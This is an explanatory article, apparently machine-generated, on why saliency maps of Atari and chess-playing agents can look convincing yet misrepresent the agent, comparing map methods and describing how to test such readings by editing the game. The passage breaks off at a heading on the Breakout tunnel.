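# Why saliency maps that look right to a human player can misrepresent a game-playing agent, and how to test them

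## Background: game-playing agents, saliency maps, and convincing versus true explanations

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses its own moves in a game. Many learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program plays a very large number of games and a training procedure adjusts it towards whatever earned points or wins. The result is a neural network, and nobody can read the reasons for its moves directly from its weights. A saliency map is a common attempt to show some of those reasons. It overlays the screen or board with bright patches marking the parts that supposedly drove the agent's move. The maps are easy to read, and a viewer who knows the game can nearly always find a sensible explanation for the bright patches, but that explanation can be wrong about the agent. Much of the evidence on this comes from studies of Atari and chess agents between 2018 and 2024.

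### What goes in and what comes out

The standard Atari agent goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which trained a network on the picture produced by the Atari 2600, an early home console. The console draws 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, sixty times a second. Mnih and colleagues turned each picture grey, shrank it and cut out a square of 84 by 84 pixels that roughly covers the playing area. They then stacked the last four squares, so the network receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values at a time. A single frame shows a ball's position but not its direction, while several frames together give an approximate velocity, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The agent chooses an action only on every fourth screen frame and repeats it in between. In the version described in *Benchmarking Batch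 Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the four stacked pictures cover 16 screen frames, about a quarter of a second of play.

The agent's input therefore differs from what a person sees on the television. It keeps only the brightness of each colour and only the frames in the current stack. Mnih and colleagues noticed that the lasers in Space Invaders blink in time with the usual four-frame skip, so the network would never receive them, although a person watching the ordinary video would see them. They used every third frame for that game instead.

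A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule that turns an observation s into a probability for each possible action a. Here the rule is the trained network. The return is the total reward, usually points, that an agent collects over an episode of play. During training, designers normally discount rewards that lie further off, and maximise

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, the setting that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, a point a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of a point now. The value of an observation is the return to expect from there on if the agent keeps following its policy.

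Mnih and colleagues' first network produced one estimate of future reward for each action. The actor-critic agents in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) take the same kind of input but output both a probability for each action and a single number for the value. During training, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, whatever the game's own scoring, so their agent could not learn that one target is worth more than another, a difference that would certainly matter to a human player.

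Agents that play board games don't need pixels as input. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave their AlphaZero program chess positions as a stack of 8 by 8 grids called planes. Each side has one plane for each type of piece, with a 1 on every square where such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. AlphaZero receives these 12 planes, plus two that record whether the position has occurred before, for each of the last eight positions. Seven more planes encode facts such as castling rights and the move count, for a total of 119. The network outputs a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, with illegal moves set to zero, and a value, which is the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

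Two features of this encoding matter when drawing a saliency map on the board. First, some of the input doesn't belong to any square. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) describes the same arrangement in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, where castling rights and the move clock each fill a whole plane uniformly. Second, some of the input is not strictly needed. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, point out that the current position already contains everything relevant to choosing a move, yet the output of a network that also receives earlier positions might depend on how the game got there. The network in AlphaZero and similar programs only proposes moves. A search through possible continuations, guided by the network, chooses the move to play,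 so a saliency map of the network explains the proposal but not the search.

### What a saliency map shows

A saliency map scores each pixel, object or piece by how much it influenced the agent's output. Researchers first used saliency maps to explain image classifiers, as *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts, and then applied them to game-playing agents, mostly for exploratory analysis.

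Some agents have two outputs, a policy and a value, so "the output" is ambiguous. Greydanus and colleagues drew a separate map for each, blue for the policy and red for the value, and the two often light up different places. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, the trained agent's policy map settled on the ball and paddle, while its value map came to highlight the upper left corner of the wall, where the agent digs a tunnel. A caption saying that "the agent attends to the tunnel" would be imprecise because it wouldn't specify the value map. Unlike agents that take four frames at once, these agents read one frame at a time and carry a memory forward. The map covers only the current frame, so it doesn't show what the agent holds in memory.

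An importance map shows that an element matters but not why, as Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. According to *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), people supply the reason by combining a saliency map with the agent's behaviour and their own concepts of the game, and reach conclusions such as "it has learned to aim at tunnels". But saliency methods work on pixels, not on concepts such as aiming, and several different concepts can correspond to the same patch of screen. Atrey and colleagues therefore treat the maps as a source of hypotheses. Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), addresses the same problem in board games and measures how far saliency maps support the interpretations people are likely to give them.

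### Plausibility and faithfulness

The terms for this problem come from research on language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", from its faithfulness, "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". For a game-playing agent, a saliency map is plausible if it convinces someone who knows the game, and faithful if it correctly shows what the policy depends on.

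A saliency map's plausibility and faithfulness can vary independently. Plausibility depends on the viewer, so the same map may convince a grandmaster but not a beginner, or the reverse. Faithfulness depends on the network. If someone retrains the agent to play by a different rule but keeps the old map, the map is now false, even though it looks as sensible as before. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. It will produce explanations that sound right, but nothing in its training ties them to the model whose decisions it is supposed to explain.

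An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by being accurate but unreadable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers a system that describes a network's internal state in words and then rebuilds the state from those words. The system could learn a private code that lets it rebuild the state perfectly but means nothing to a reader.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to test its faithfulness. Anyone who needs the explanation doesn't already understand the model, so they can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. Practical usefulness is also poor evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with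 highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights don't show how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any summary of a network loses something, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than classifying explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

Researchers have no known correct explanation of a trained agent to compare a saliency map with. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) write in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that a saliency map of such a system can be "plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell". They rebuild the Atari console as software in which every step is known and gradient-based explanation methods can run, so that researchers can test those methods on a system they already understand. This provides ground truth for the console but not for the network that plays on it, so researchers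 still have to study the network by changing something and observing the effect.

The result of a faithfulness test depends on how the test changes the input. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The sufficiency test keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation marks, and gives a high score if the output barely drops. The comprehensiveness test deletes those parts and gives a high score if the output drops a lot.

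A convincing explanation can differ from a true one. For example, suppose an agent in a driving game gives braking a probability of 0.9. Of this, 0.6 comes from a hazard signal and 0.3 comes from the car in front. Two warning lights display the hazard signal, and the agent needs only one of them. Map A marks one of the lights, and map B marks the car.

| | Braking probability with only the marked part kept | Braking probability with the marked part deleted |
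|---|---|---|
| Map A (one light) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Map B (the car) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Map A scores better on sufficiency, because the light alone preserves more of the output. Map B scores better on comprehensiveness, because deleting one light changes nothing while the other is still on. The tests disagree even though neither is faulty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring explanations to be faithful leaves choices open, including exactly which claim about the model the explanation is meant to express, and that whoever runs the test has to justify those choices.

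### Four questions that one heat map invites

With game-playing agents, a bright patch can pass for an answer to at least four questions:

1. What would a good human player look at?
2. What does the agent's output react to?
3. What does this policy need in order to play well?
4. What would any policy need in order to play well?

A chess player can judge whether an explanation of a move is convincing without examining the network. In one position in *Explain Your Move* (2019), a queen moves to d4, where it protects a pawn on g7. Anyone explaining that move to a student would point to the pawn. That explanation relies on knowledge of chess, and the move would protect the pawn even if the program had chosen it for a different reason.

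To find out what an agent's output reacts to, researchers alter part of a single observation and measure how much the action probabilities or the value change. In the racing game Enduro, Greydanus and colleagues found that their agent's policy map highlighted the mountains on the horizon but not a rival car the agent should have been avoiding. They guessed that the agent used the mountains as an anchor for steering. The agent played worse than humans do, so a reaction doesn't show that the agent is playing sensibly. It also doesn't show that the agent needs the object to choose its action. If blurring an object lowers the probability of steering left from 0.9 to 0.8, the map registers a change, but the agent will most likely still steer left.

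J(π) is the average return of policy π over whole games played normally, and J(π, without X) is its average return when object X is missing from the input. The policy needs X if J(π, without X) is well below J(π), provided the drop comes from the missing information and not from the strangeness of the altered screen. The agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested in Pong need the opponent's paddle in this sense, although an agent trained without it can still play the game.

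Whether every policy needs an input feature X to play well depends on how the best return achievable with X compares with the best achievable without it. One policy that plays well without X is enough to prove that X is dispensable. Showing that every policy needs X is harder, because the argument has to rest on the rules of the game and on what else in the input might carry the same information. In the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, ghost colour may be a feature that every policy needs, because it separates dangerous ghosts from those the player can safely attack, as Delfosse and colleagues note. Even if playing well requires a feature, a particular agent may not use it. Greydanus and colleagues describe partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents that did not track the ghosts at all and were caught by them.

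Someone who assumes that a policy needs the same information a human would can be wrong in two ways. The policy may need something a human would dismiss, such as the opponent's paddle when the task is to hit the ball. It may also not need something a human considers essential. For example, Hammersborg and Strümke's method assigned rather low importance to a chess king one move away from checkmate.

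## What each kind of saliency map measures

The numbers in a saliency map mean different things depending on how they are calculated. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) distinguish three approaches in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. Gradient methods calculate the slope of the network's output with respect to each pixel. Propagation methods pass the output's score backwards through the network, layer by layer. Perturbation methods alter a region of the input and measure how much the output changes. Other researchers build attention into the network, so that it computes weights over the screen as it plays, or train a second network to produce a mask. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works on saliency maps, 15 of which use attention.

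The maps also differ in which output they track. Many Atari agents output a Q-value, written Q(s, a), for each action. It estimates the return to expect after taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. Subtracting the value of the situation, V(s), gives the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Wang, Schaul and colleagues report that for an agent trained on the submarine game Seaquest, the average value was about 15, while the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions was only about 0.04. An object could therefore shift every Q-value by 1 without changing the agent's action, while a shift of 0.05 in a single Q-value could change it. For this reason, Huber and colleagues scored saliency methods separately on value and on advantage, and found that a method can perform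 quite differently on the two.

### Gradient maps

A gradient map, also known as a Jacobian map, gives each pixel the slope of the output at the current screen. Iyer, Li and colleagues, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, explain it as a straight-line approximation. Near a screen s₀,

Q(s, a) ≈ w · s + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

and w has one entry per pixel. If an entry is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the Q-value by about 0.02. One backward pass through the network gives all the entries.

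Wang and colleagues designed a network with one branch for the value and another for the advantages, so they could draw a map for each:

value map = |∂V(s)/∂s|

advantage map = |∂A(s, â)/∂s|

Here â is the action with the highest advantage. The bars denote the absolute value of each slope, so the map doesn't distinguish a pixel that raises the output from one that lowers it.

A slope describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the value rises with the brightness of an enemy until the brightness reaches 0.5, and stays flat above that. For an enemy of brightness 0.8 the slope is zero, so the gradient map leaves it dark, even though painting the enemy out would change the value a lot. Greydanus and colleagues also object that moving the pixels in the direction of the gradient usually produces a picture that doesn't resemble a real screen. The map may therefore describe sensitivity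 to changes that never happen in the game. SmoothGrad, a variant, averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the screen. This reduces the speckle, but the map still measures slopes.

### Blur maps

Greydanus and colleagues used a visible change instead. For each location (i, j) they made an altered copy of the current frame I,

I′ = I × (1 − M) + B × M

where B is a blurred copy of the whole frame and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades out over a few pixels. The multiplication works pixel by pixel, so the copy is blurry around (i, j) and unchanged elsewhere. If the ball in Pong is there, the blur smears it and makes its position uncertain. They ran the network on both versions and computed two scores:

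policy score = ½ Σ (zₐ − z′ₐ)², summed over all actions a

value score = ½ (V − V′)²

The zₐ are the network's raw scores for the actions. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by dividing each action's exp(zₐ) by the sum of these exponentials over all actions. To save time, Greydanus and colleagues computed a saliency score only at every fifth pixel in each direction, so each map of their 80 by 80 frames required 256 blurred copies.

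Because the policy score squares the changes and sums them over all actions, it doesn't show whether an action's score rose or fell, and it doesn't single out the action the agent took. A region can be bright because blurring it changes the scores of two actions that the agent was never going to choose. The policy score also uses raw scores rather than probabilities, so if blurring a region raises all the raw scores by 1 in a game with six actions, the policy score is ½ × 6 = 3 even though every probability stays the same. Greydanus and colleagues preferred raw scores because they produced sharper maps, but sharper maps aren't necessarily more faithful to the agent. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) used the same blur but compared probabilities, which would give this region a score of zero.

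### Object maps

Iyer and colleagues remove whole objects. Their program slides a small template picture of each kind of object across the screen to find where it occurs. It then paints one object over in the background colour, which gives an altered screen s₀′, and computes

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀′, a)

for the action a that the agent chose. A positive w marks what they term a "good" object, one whose presence raises the predicted return. A negative w marks a "bad" one. The map therefore keeps the sign that the blur map loses, and it refers to one action.

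This kind of map doesn't compare the Q-value of the agent's chosen action with those of the other actions. If a ghost lowers the Q-values of all four directions by the same amount, it gets a large negative score for whichever direction the agent takes, even though it doesn't affect the choice. The map also depends on a list of templates that a person draws up, so it omits anything the agent relies on that nobody thought to list.

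### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* presents SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which scores a feature by its effect on the chosen action relative to the alternatives. SARFA needs only Q-values, so it also works for Stockfish, a chess program that chooses moves by search.

In the paper's main example, Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, where it attacks Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7 at once. The move works because a white knight on a4 guards b6. White's queen on d1 takes no part in the tactic, but removing it makes White's prospects much worse whatever White plays, so value maps and object maps highlight the queen. Removing a black pawn on c6 improves a different move, bishop to b4, but does not change the prospects of bishop to b6. A policy map that sums over all moves therefore highlights the pawn. SARFA is meant to give the knight a high score and both the queen and the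 pawn low ones.

The calculation starts with the original position s, the altered position s′ and the chosen move â. It includes only moves that are legal in both positions.

1. Turn the Q-values into probabilities with softmax: P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), summed over all moves b.
2. Compute the fall in the chosen move's probability: Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).
3. Leave out the chosen move and apply softmax to the remaining ones, which gives Pᵣ(s, a) and Pᵣ(s′, a).
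4. Measure how far the remaining moves have shifted relative to one another, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence: D = Σ Pᵣ(s′, a) ln [Pᵣ(s′, a) / Pᵣ(s, a)].
5. Convert the divergence to a similarity between 0 and 1: K = 1 / (1 + D).
6. Take the harmonic mean of K and Δp: S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The harmonic mean of two numbers is low if either number is low. If removing a piece, such as the white queen, changes every Q-value by the same amount, the softmax probabilities stay the same, so Δp and the piece's score are both zero. A piece gets a low K, which also lowers its score, when removing it substantially changes the other moves' probabilities relative to one another.

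For example, suppose that removing a piece lowers the chosen move's probability from 0.60 to 0.30, so Δp = 0.30. If the other moves keep their relative weights, then D = 0, K = 1 and

S = (2 × 1 × 0.30) / (1 + 0.30) ≈ 0.46

If the divergence is 3, then K = 0.25 and

S = (2 × 0.25 × 0.30) / (0.25 + 0.30) ≈ 0.27

A divergence of 3 is a drastic change. It occurs, for instance, when one move's share of the weight among the alternatives rises from 5% to nearly 100%, since ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3. Even then the score falls by less than half, so SARFA dims pieces like the c6 pawn but doesn't remove them from the map.

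If removing a piece makes the chosen move more likely, Δp is negative and the formula can give a score outside the range from 0 to 1. With Δp = −0.30 and K = 0.25, the score is 3. A program therefore has to handle such pieces separately, for example by giving them a score of zero. The formula also doesn't define a score for the piece that makes the move, because removing that piece makes the move illegal.

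The SARFA score also depends on the scale of the Q-values. If an agent has only two actions and their Q-values differ by 0.04, the gap that Wang and colleagues found in Seaquest, softmax gives the better action a probability of 0.51. If removing an object reverses the gap, that probability falls to 0.49, and the SARFA score is about 0.04. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value would switch actions, but the object would barely show on the map.

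### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't change the input at all. It starts with the output's score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below that one, and continues down to the pixels. The general rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer and qᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i in the lower layer to neuron j. The shares of each Rⱼ add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

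The map depends on how one defines a contribution. For Atari agents, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts only positive contributions in most layers. Suppose a neuron has relevance 6 and its three inputs contributed +2, +1 and −1. The positive contributions total 3, so the inputs receive relevance of 4, 2 and 0. At the lowest layer, the study divides relevance according to the squared weights alone. A pixel's share there doesn't depend on its brightness, so even a black pixel can receive relevance.

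Relevance divides a score among parts of the screen, but it doesn't predict what would happen if one of those parts were missing. An object may receive 30% of the relevance and still be unnecessary because another object provides the same information.

The study used this method partly because its maps are cleaner. In a custom version of Pong, gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps all placed more than 60% of their total saliency on the background, while relevance propagation placed a larger share on the balls, paddles and displayed scores. That makes its maps easier to read, but it isn't evidence that they are more faithful, because nobody knows in advance how much these agents depend on the background.

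### Attention inside the network

Mott and colleagues built an agent that produces maps as part of choosing its actions. A visual network first turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells and gives each cell c two lists of numbers, a key k and a content vector v. The agent's memory of earlier frames produces a third list, the query q. The attention weight of a cell is

αc = exp(q · kc) / Σ exp(q · kd), summed over all cells d

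and the part of the network that chooses the action receives the screen only as the weighted sum Σ αc vc. The agent produces four queries at each step, and so has four attention maps.

The weights measure how much each cell contributes to the summary, not how much the action would change if that cell were removed. Later layers may make little use of the information from a heavily weighted cell. Each cell also draws on a patch of the screen and, through a memory in the visual network, on earlier frames, so a bright cell may reflect something that has since moved away.

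Mott and colleagues tested whether the agent needs the map's dark cells. They set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and let the agent play Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Its performance did not get worse, which is good evidence that it doesn't need the dark cells in those games. The test left the bright cells in place, so it can't show that the agent needs all of them.

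With softmax, the weights in each map must add up to 1, so some part of the screen carries weight in every frame, even when nothing on it affects the action. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, dropped this constraint, so the weights in their network can be small everywhere. Forcing the weights to add up to 1 lowered the score in five of six games. They draw the map by shading the whole patch of screen that feeds each cell. A version with smaller patches produced sharper maps but played worse.

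An attention map also applies only to the network that contains it. When Mott and colleagues drew blur maps of the value in Ms. Pac-Man, an ordinary agent's map highlighted mostly the displayed score, while the attention agent's map highlighted paths through the maze. Adding attention to an existing agent and retraining it may therefore produce maps that do not describe the original agent.

### Why two correct maps of one state can differ

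| Map | Change to the input | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Very small, pixel by pixel | Slope of one output, such as a Q-value or the value |
| Blur (policy) | Blurred patch of the current frame | Size of the change in all actions' scores together |
| Blur (value) | Blurred patch of the current frame | Size of the change in predicted return |
| Object | Whole object painted over | Rise or fall in the chosen action's Q-value |
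| SARFA | Piece removed or patch blurred | Fall in the chosen action's probability, marked down if the alternatives shift too |
| Relevance propagation | None | Share of the output's score traced back to each pixel |
| Attention | None | Weight of each grid cell in the network's summary of the screen |

An invented example, using a position like the one with the bishop on b6, shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose White has three moves, with Q-values of 3 (bishop to b6), −1 (bishop to b4) and 2 (some other move), and the position's value is the highest of the three. In this example, the policy map compares probabilities, and the object map removes a piece instead of painting over it.

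| Piece removed | Q-values afterwards | Value map | Policy map | Object map | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen | −2, −6, −3 | 12.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| White knight | 0, −1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.76 |
| Black pawn | 3, 4, 2 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.37 |

Every number in the table is correct. The queen is the brightest piece on the value and object maps but does not appear on the other two. The policy map gives the knight and the pawn nearly the same saliency, while the object map gives the pawn none.

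If the pawn is removed, the agent plays bishop to b4 instead of bishop to b6. SARFA still gives the pawn a low score because it is designed to explain why bishop to b6 is good, and the pawn is irrelevant to that. But the pawn is a large part of why the agent preferred b6 to b4, so the agent's choice depends on it even though it is dim on the map. The map also depends on which move is being explained. In the position with the queen move to d4, SARFA highlights the pawn on g7 for that move but not for the program's other two leading moves.

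Policy and value maps can differ just as sharply on a real Atari screen. Wang and colleagues compared gradient maps for value and advantage on two frames of the racing game Enduro. On an empty stretch of road, the value map highlighted the horizon, where new cars appear, and the displayed score. The advantage map was nearly blank, since steering hardly matters when there is nothing to hit. In the other frame, with a car immediately ahead, the advantage map lit up. Anyone shown only the value map of the empty road might conclude that the agent was using the horizon to decide how to steer.

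*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates questions about an agent's behaviour (which action it takes), predictions (what return it expects) and outcomes (what return it actually collects). Policy maps and SARFA concern behaviour, value maps and object maps concern predictions, and none of the maps in this section measures outcomes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), by the same researchers, showed that crediting features with changes in the value estimate explains neither how the agent acts nor how well it does. Such credits assume that the agent still observes everything when it acts, so a bright patch on a value map is not evidence that the agent would lose points if it couldn't see that part of the screen.

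Each of these maps describes one moment of play. To describe a whole strategy, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds up the relevance that falls on each object and averages it over 50 inputs. In Breakout, two kinds of agent that learn Q-values ended training with about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, while two kinds that learn a policy directly had about 20% there. Despite this difference, both kinds that learn a policy directly and one of the kinds that learn Q-values scored around 400 points. The average depends on the choice of frames, and the study used only those in which every object was present and none overlapped, which could leave out some of the most decisive moments. An average can also hide a dependence that matters only occasionally, such as an agent's dependence on the car ahead in Enduro.

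### What the maps cannot show

A saliency map doesn't show why a region matters. Several value maps highlight the displayed score, but an agent might use the digits to track how far the game has advanced, or it might react to a change in them as a sign that a reward has just arrived. Blurring the digits disrupts both uses, so it can't distinguish between them. A map can also mislead about which region matters. In the custom Pong game, gradient and blur maps gave the agent's displayed score more weight than relevance propagation did. The study suggests that some of the paddle's saliency may spill over onto the digits when the paddle is near the top of the screen.

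Methods that remove one thing at a time also fail when several things produce a result together. Beechey and colleagues use a voting example to show how credit can be shared among parties, and it also illustrates this problem. In a parliament of 100 members, parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. A vote needs a majority, so any two parties can pass it. If all three vote in favour and one withdraws, the vote still passes. Removing one party at a time would therefore give all three a saliency score of zero, even though their votes together produce the majority.

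Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, avoid this by considering every order in which the parties might join. Whichever party joins second turns a losing vote into a winning one. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a credit of ⅓. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, for an agent, the credits for one action add up to the difference between the action's probability when all features are known and its probability when none are. A chess position with all 32 pieces has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, subsets of pieces, and an Atari screen has vastly more subsets of pixels. Any practical version therefore has to group features or sample from the combinations. It also has to specify what the network receives in place of the missing features.

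Most methods that alter the input give empty space a score of zero, even when it matters. An empty chess square has no piece to remove, and blurring a uniformly black area of an Atari screen leaves it unchanged. *Explain Your Move* includes a position in which White gives up the queen on h7. Once Black's king takes it, a white rook goes to h5 and delivers checkmate. SARFA highlights the queen, the rook and a bishop that guards the king's escape square on g6. The rook can give check only because h6, the square between it and the king, is empty, but a map made by removing pieces cannot mark h6. The paper suggests adding pieces to empty squares as a future remedy. Kings can't be scored by removal either, because a position without a king is illegal.

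The absence of an object can matter just as much in Atari games. Mott and colleagues observed that their agent often attended to an empty spot some distance from the player, like a trip wire. In Space Invaders, it attended to two such spots beside its ship, and the ship moved away when a bullet crossed one. Before a bullet arrives, a blur map would leave both spots dark. Gradient maps can register an empty spot because the gradient at a black pixel can be large, but they measure the effect of making that pixel slightly brighter, which is very different from a bullet arriving.

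## Turning a reading of the map into a claim, and testing it by changing the game

The trip-wire account of Space Invaders links two bright spots to a movement of the ship and proposes a purpose for the spots. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 such claims, including this one, to find out how researchers were using saliency maps. They started from 90 papers that cited work on gradient, blur, object or attention maps, and found the claims in 11 of them, all about Atari games. In every claim, researchers interpreted the bright areas as the agent's focus. In 40 of the 46 (87%), they also proposed an explanation of what the agent was doing. They ran further experiments for only three of the 46 (7%).

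The percentages are shares of claims, not of papers, and 17 of the claims come from one 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues, who tested none of them. Without that paper, the share with an experiment would be 3 in 29, or about 10%, which is still low. Maier and colleagues add that Greydanus and colleagues verified their blur maps only once, in an experiment where they had planted the relevant feature themselves.

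The three experiments in the survey were simple. One group suspected that its Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when oxygen ran low, so they let it play several games and found it mostly died of suffocation. Another group suspected that its Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. When they added a pellet right beside a route the agent had followed in training, it went past without eating the pellet. The same group turned the triangular formation of aliens in Space Invaders upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left edge, as it had in training, and failed to clear the screen.

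Many of the other claims would be hard to test as worded. In Enduro, for example, the bright patch moved from the cars to the counter when the agent had only 13 cars left to overtake, and the researchers wrote that "the agent celebrates in advance". This is hard to test because it isn't clear how the agent would have acted differently if it had not been celebrating.

### From a caption to a testable claim

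Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every such claim in one form:

{objects X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

The paper's main example is the popular claim that Breakout agents aim at tunnels. In this form, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. The step from the salient bricks to what the agent has learned is an inference someone has drawn from the map, and it can be tested because it predicts a behaviour.

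One of the vaguer claims in the survey is about Seaquest, where the player's submarine rescues divers and shoots enemies. The saliency map highlighted a diver, the agent fired at it, and the researchers concluded that the agent had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask how anyone could show that an agent had not misunderstood something. The claim could be rewritten to say that divers are salient, so the agent has learned to represent divers and enemies alike, and therefore fires at a diver as often as at an enemy in the same place.

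To test the new version, a researcher could pause the game with a diver in front of the submarine, replace the diver with an enemy, and then leave the spot empty. For example, firing probabilities of 0.8 for the enemy, 0.8 for the diver and 0.1 for empty water would support the claim, while 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would refute it. A probability of 0.8 in all three cases would mean that the agent is just as likely to fire whatever is in front of it.

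Even the first result wouldn't establish the middle part of the claim, because a network could represent divers and enemies differently and still fire at both. A behavioural experiment can therefore refute a claim about a representation more easily than prove one.

### Changing the game and changing the picture

A game's state, including object positions and the score, determines the picture. The network turns the picture into action probabilities, and the chosen action changes the state. A researcher can change either the state or the picture, and Atrey and colleagues sort these changes by what else they affect.

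| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concepts in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stay the same | Adding faint noise to the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stay the same | Mirroring the wall of bricks |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Change | Moving the player to a new position |

"Fat-hand" is a term from causal modelling for a clumsy intervention, one that alters relevant things the experimenter didn't mean to change. Whether a change is fat-hand or semantics-preserving depends on the claim being tested. If we move a tunnel sideways in Breakout, there is still a tunnel, but its distance from the ball changes, so the move would be fat-hand for a claim about that distance.

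Most saliency methods distort the picture after the game has drawn it. The result may be a screen that the game could never produce, and nothing in training determines how the network should respond to it. Changing the game's state avoids this because the game draws the new screen by its own rules and the rest of the game stays consistent with the change. For example, if a researcher paints over a brick in Breakout, the ball bounces off a patch that looks empty because the brick is still in the game's state. Deleting the brick from the state lets the ball fly through the gap.

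Deleting an object changes the task as well as the picture. If the agent then scores less, it may have lost information it was using, or the game may have become harder. To test whether the agent needs to see an object, a researcher can instead make the object invisible while it continues to act in the game, as Delfosse and colleagues did with the opponent in Pong.

The standard Atari research software made it hard to edit a game in progress, so in *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rewrote Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders from scratch. Researchers can pause these games at any point, export and edit the state, and resume play. The originals' source code isn't available, so the copies aren't exact. To check them, Tosch and colleagues trained 30 agents per game on each version, using three learning algorithms, and found broadly similar performance. They exclude Space Invaders from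 this finding, since they copied only its first level and the scores aren't comparable. Atrey and colleagues used the Breakout and Amidar copies in their experiments.

A newer tool, HackAtari, keeps the original games and overwrites values in the console's memory while they run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In one, the cars in Freeway stand still while the player's chicken crosses the road. In another, the shields in Space Invaders are one or three pixels further to the right. Blüml and colleagues prefer changes that make a game easier or leave it about as hard, because a lower score on a harder game is weak evidence of how the agent was playing before. On about 30 variations of 17 games, every type of agent they tested did much worse, although one, IMPALA,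 still averaged above the human expert level. They had 128 people play 15 of the games and a variation of each, and the people coped far better.

Even a screen drawn by the game itself can be unlike anything the agent met in training, although agents can sometimes cope with unfamiliar screens. Tosch and colleagues launched the ball in Breakout at 72 different angles, most of which their agent had probably never encountered, and it coped with most of them. It scored nothing when the ball travelled horizontally, but no player could have scored because the ball never comes down. With some vertical launches, the agent kept hitting the ball straight up from the exact centre of the paddle and made no progress. A drop in score after a change to the game may therefore come from the information the researcher altered, a harder task or unfamiliarity alone, and the experiment has to distinguish between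 these causes.

### The Breakout tunnel

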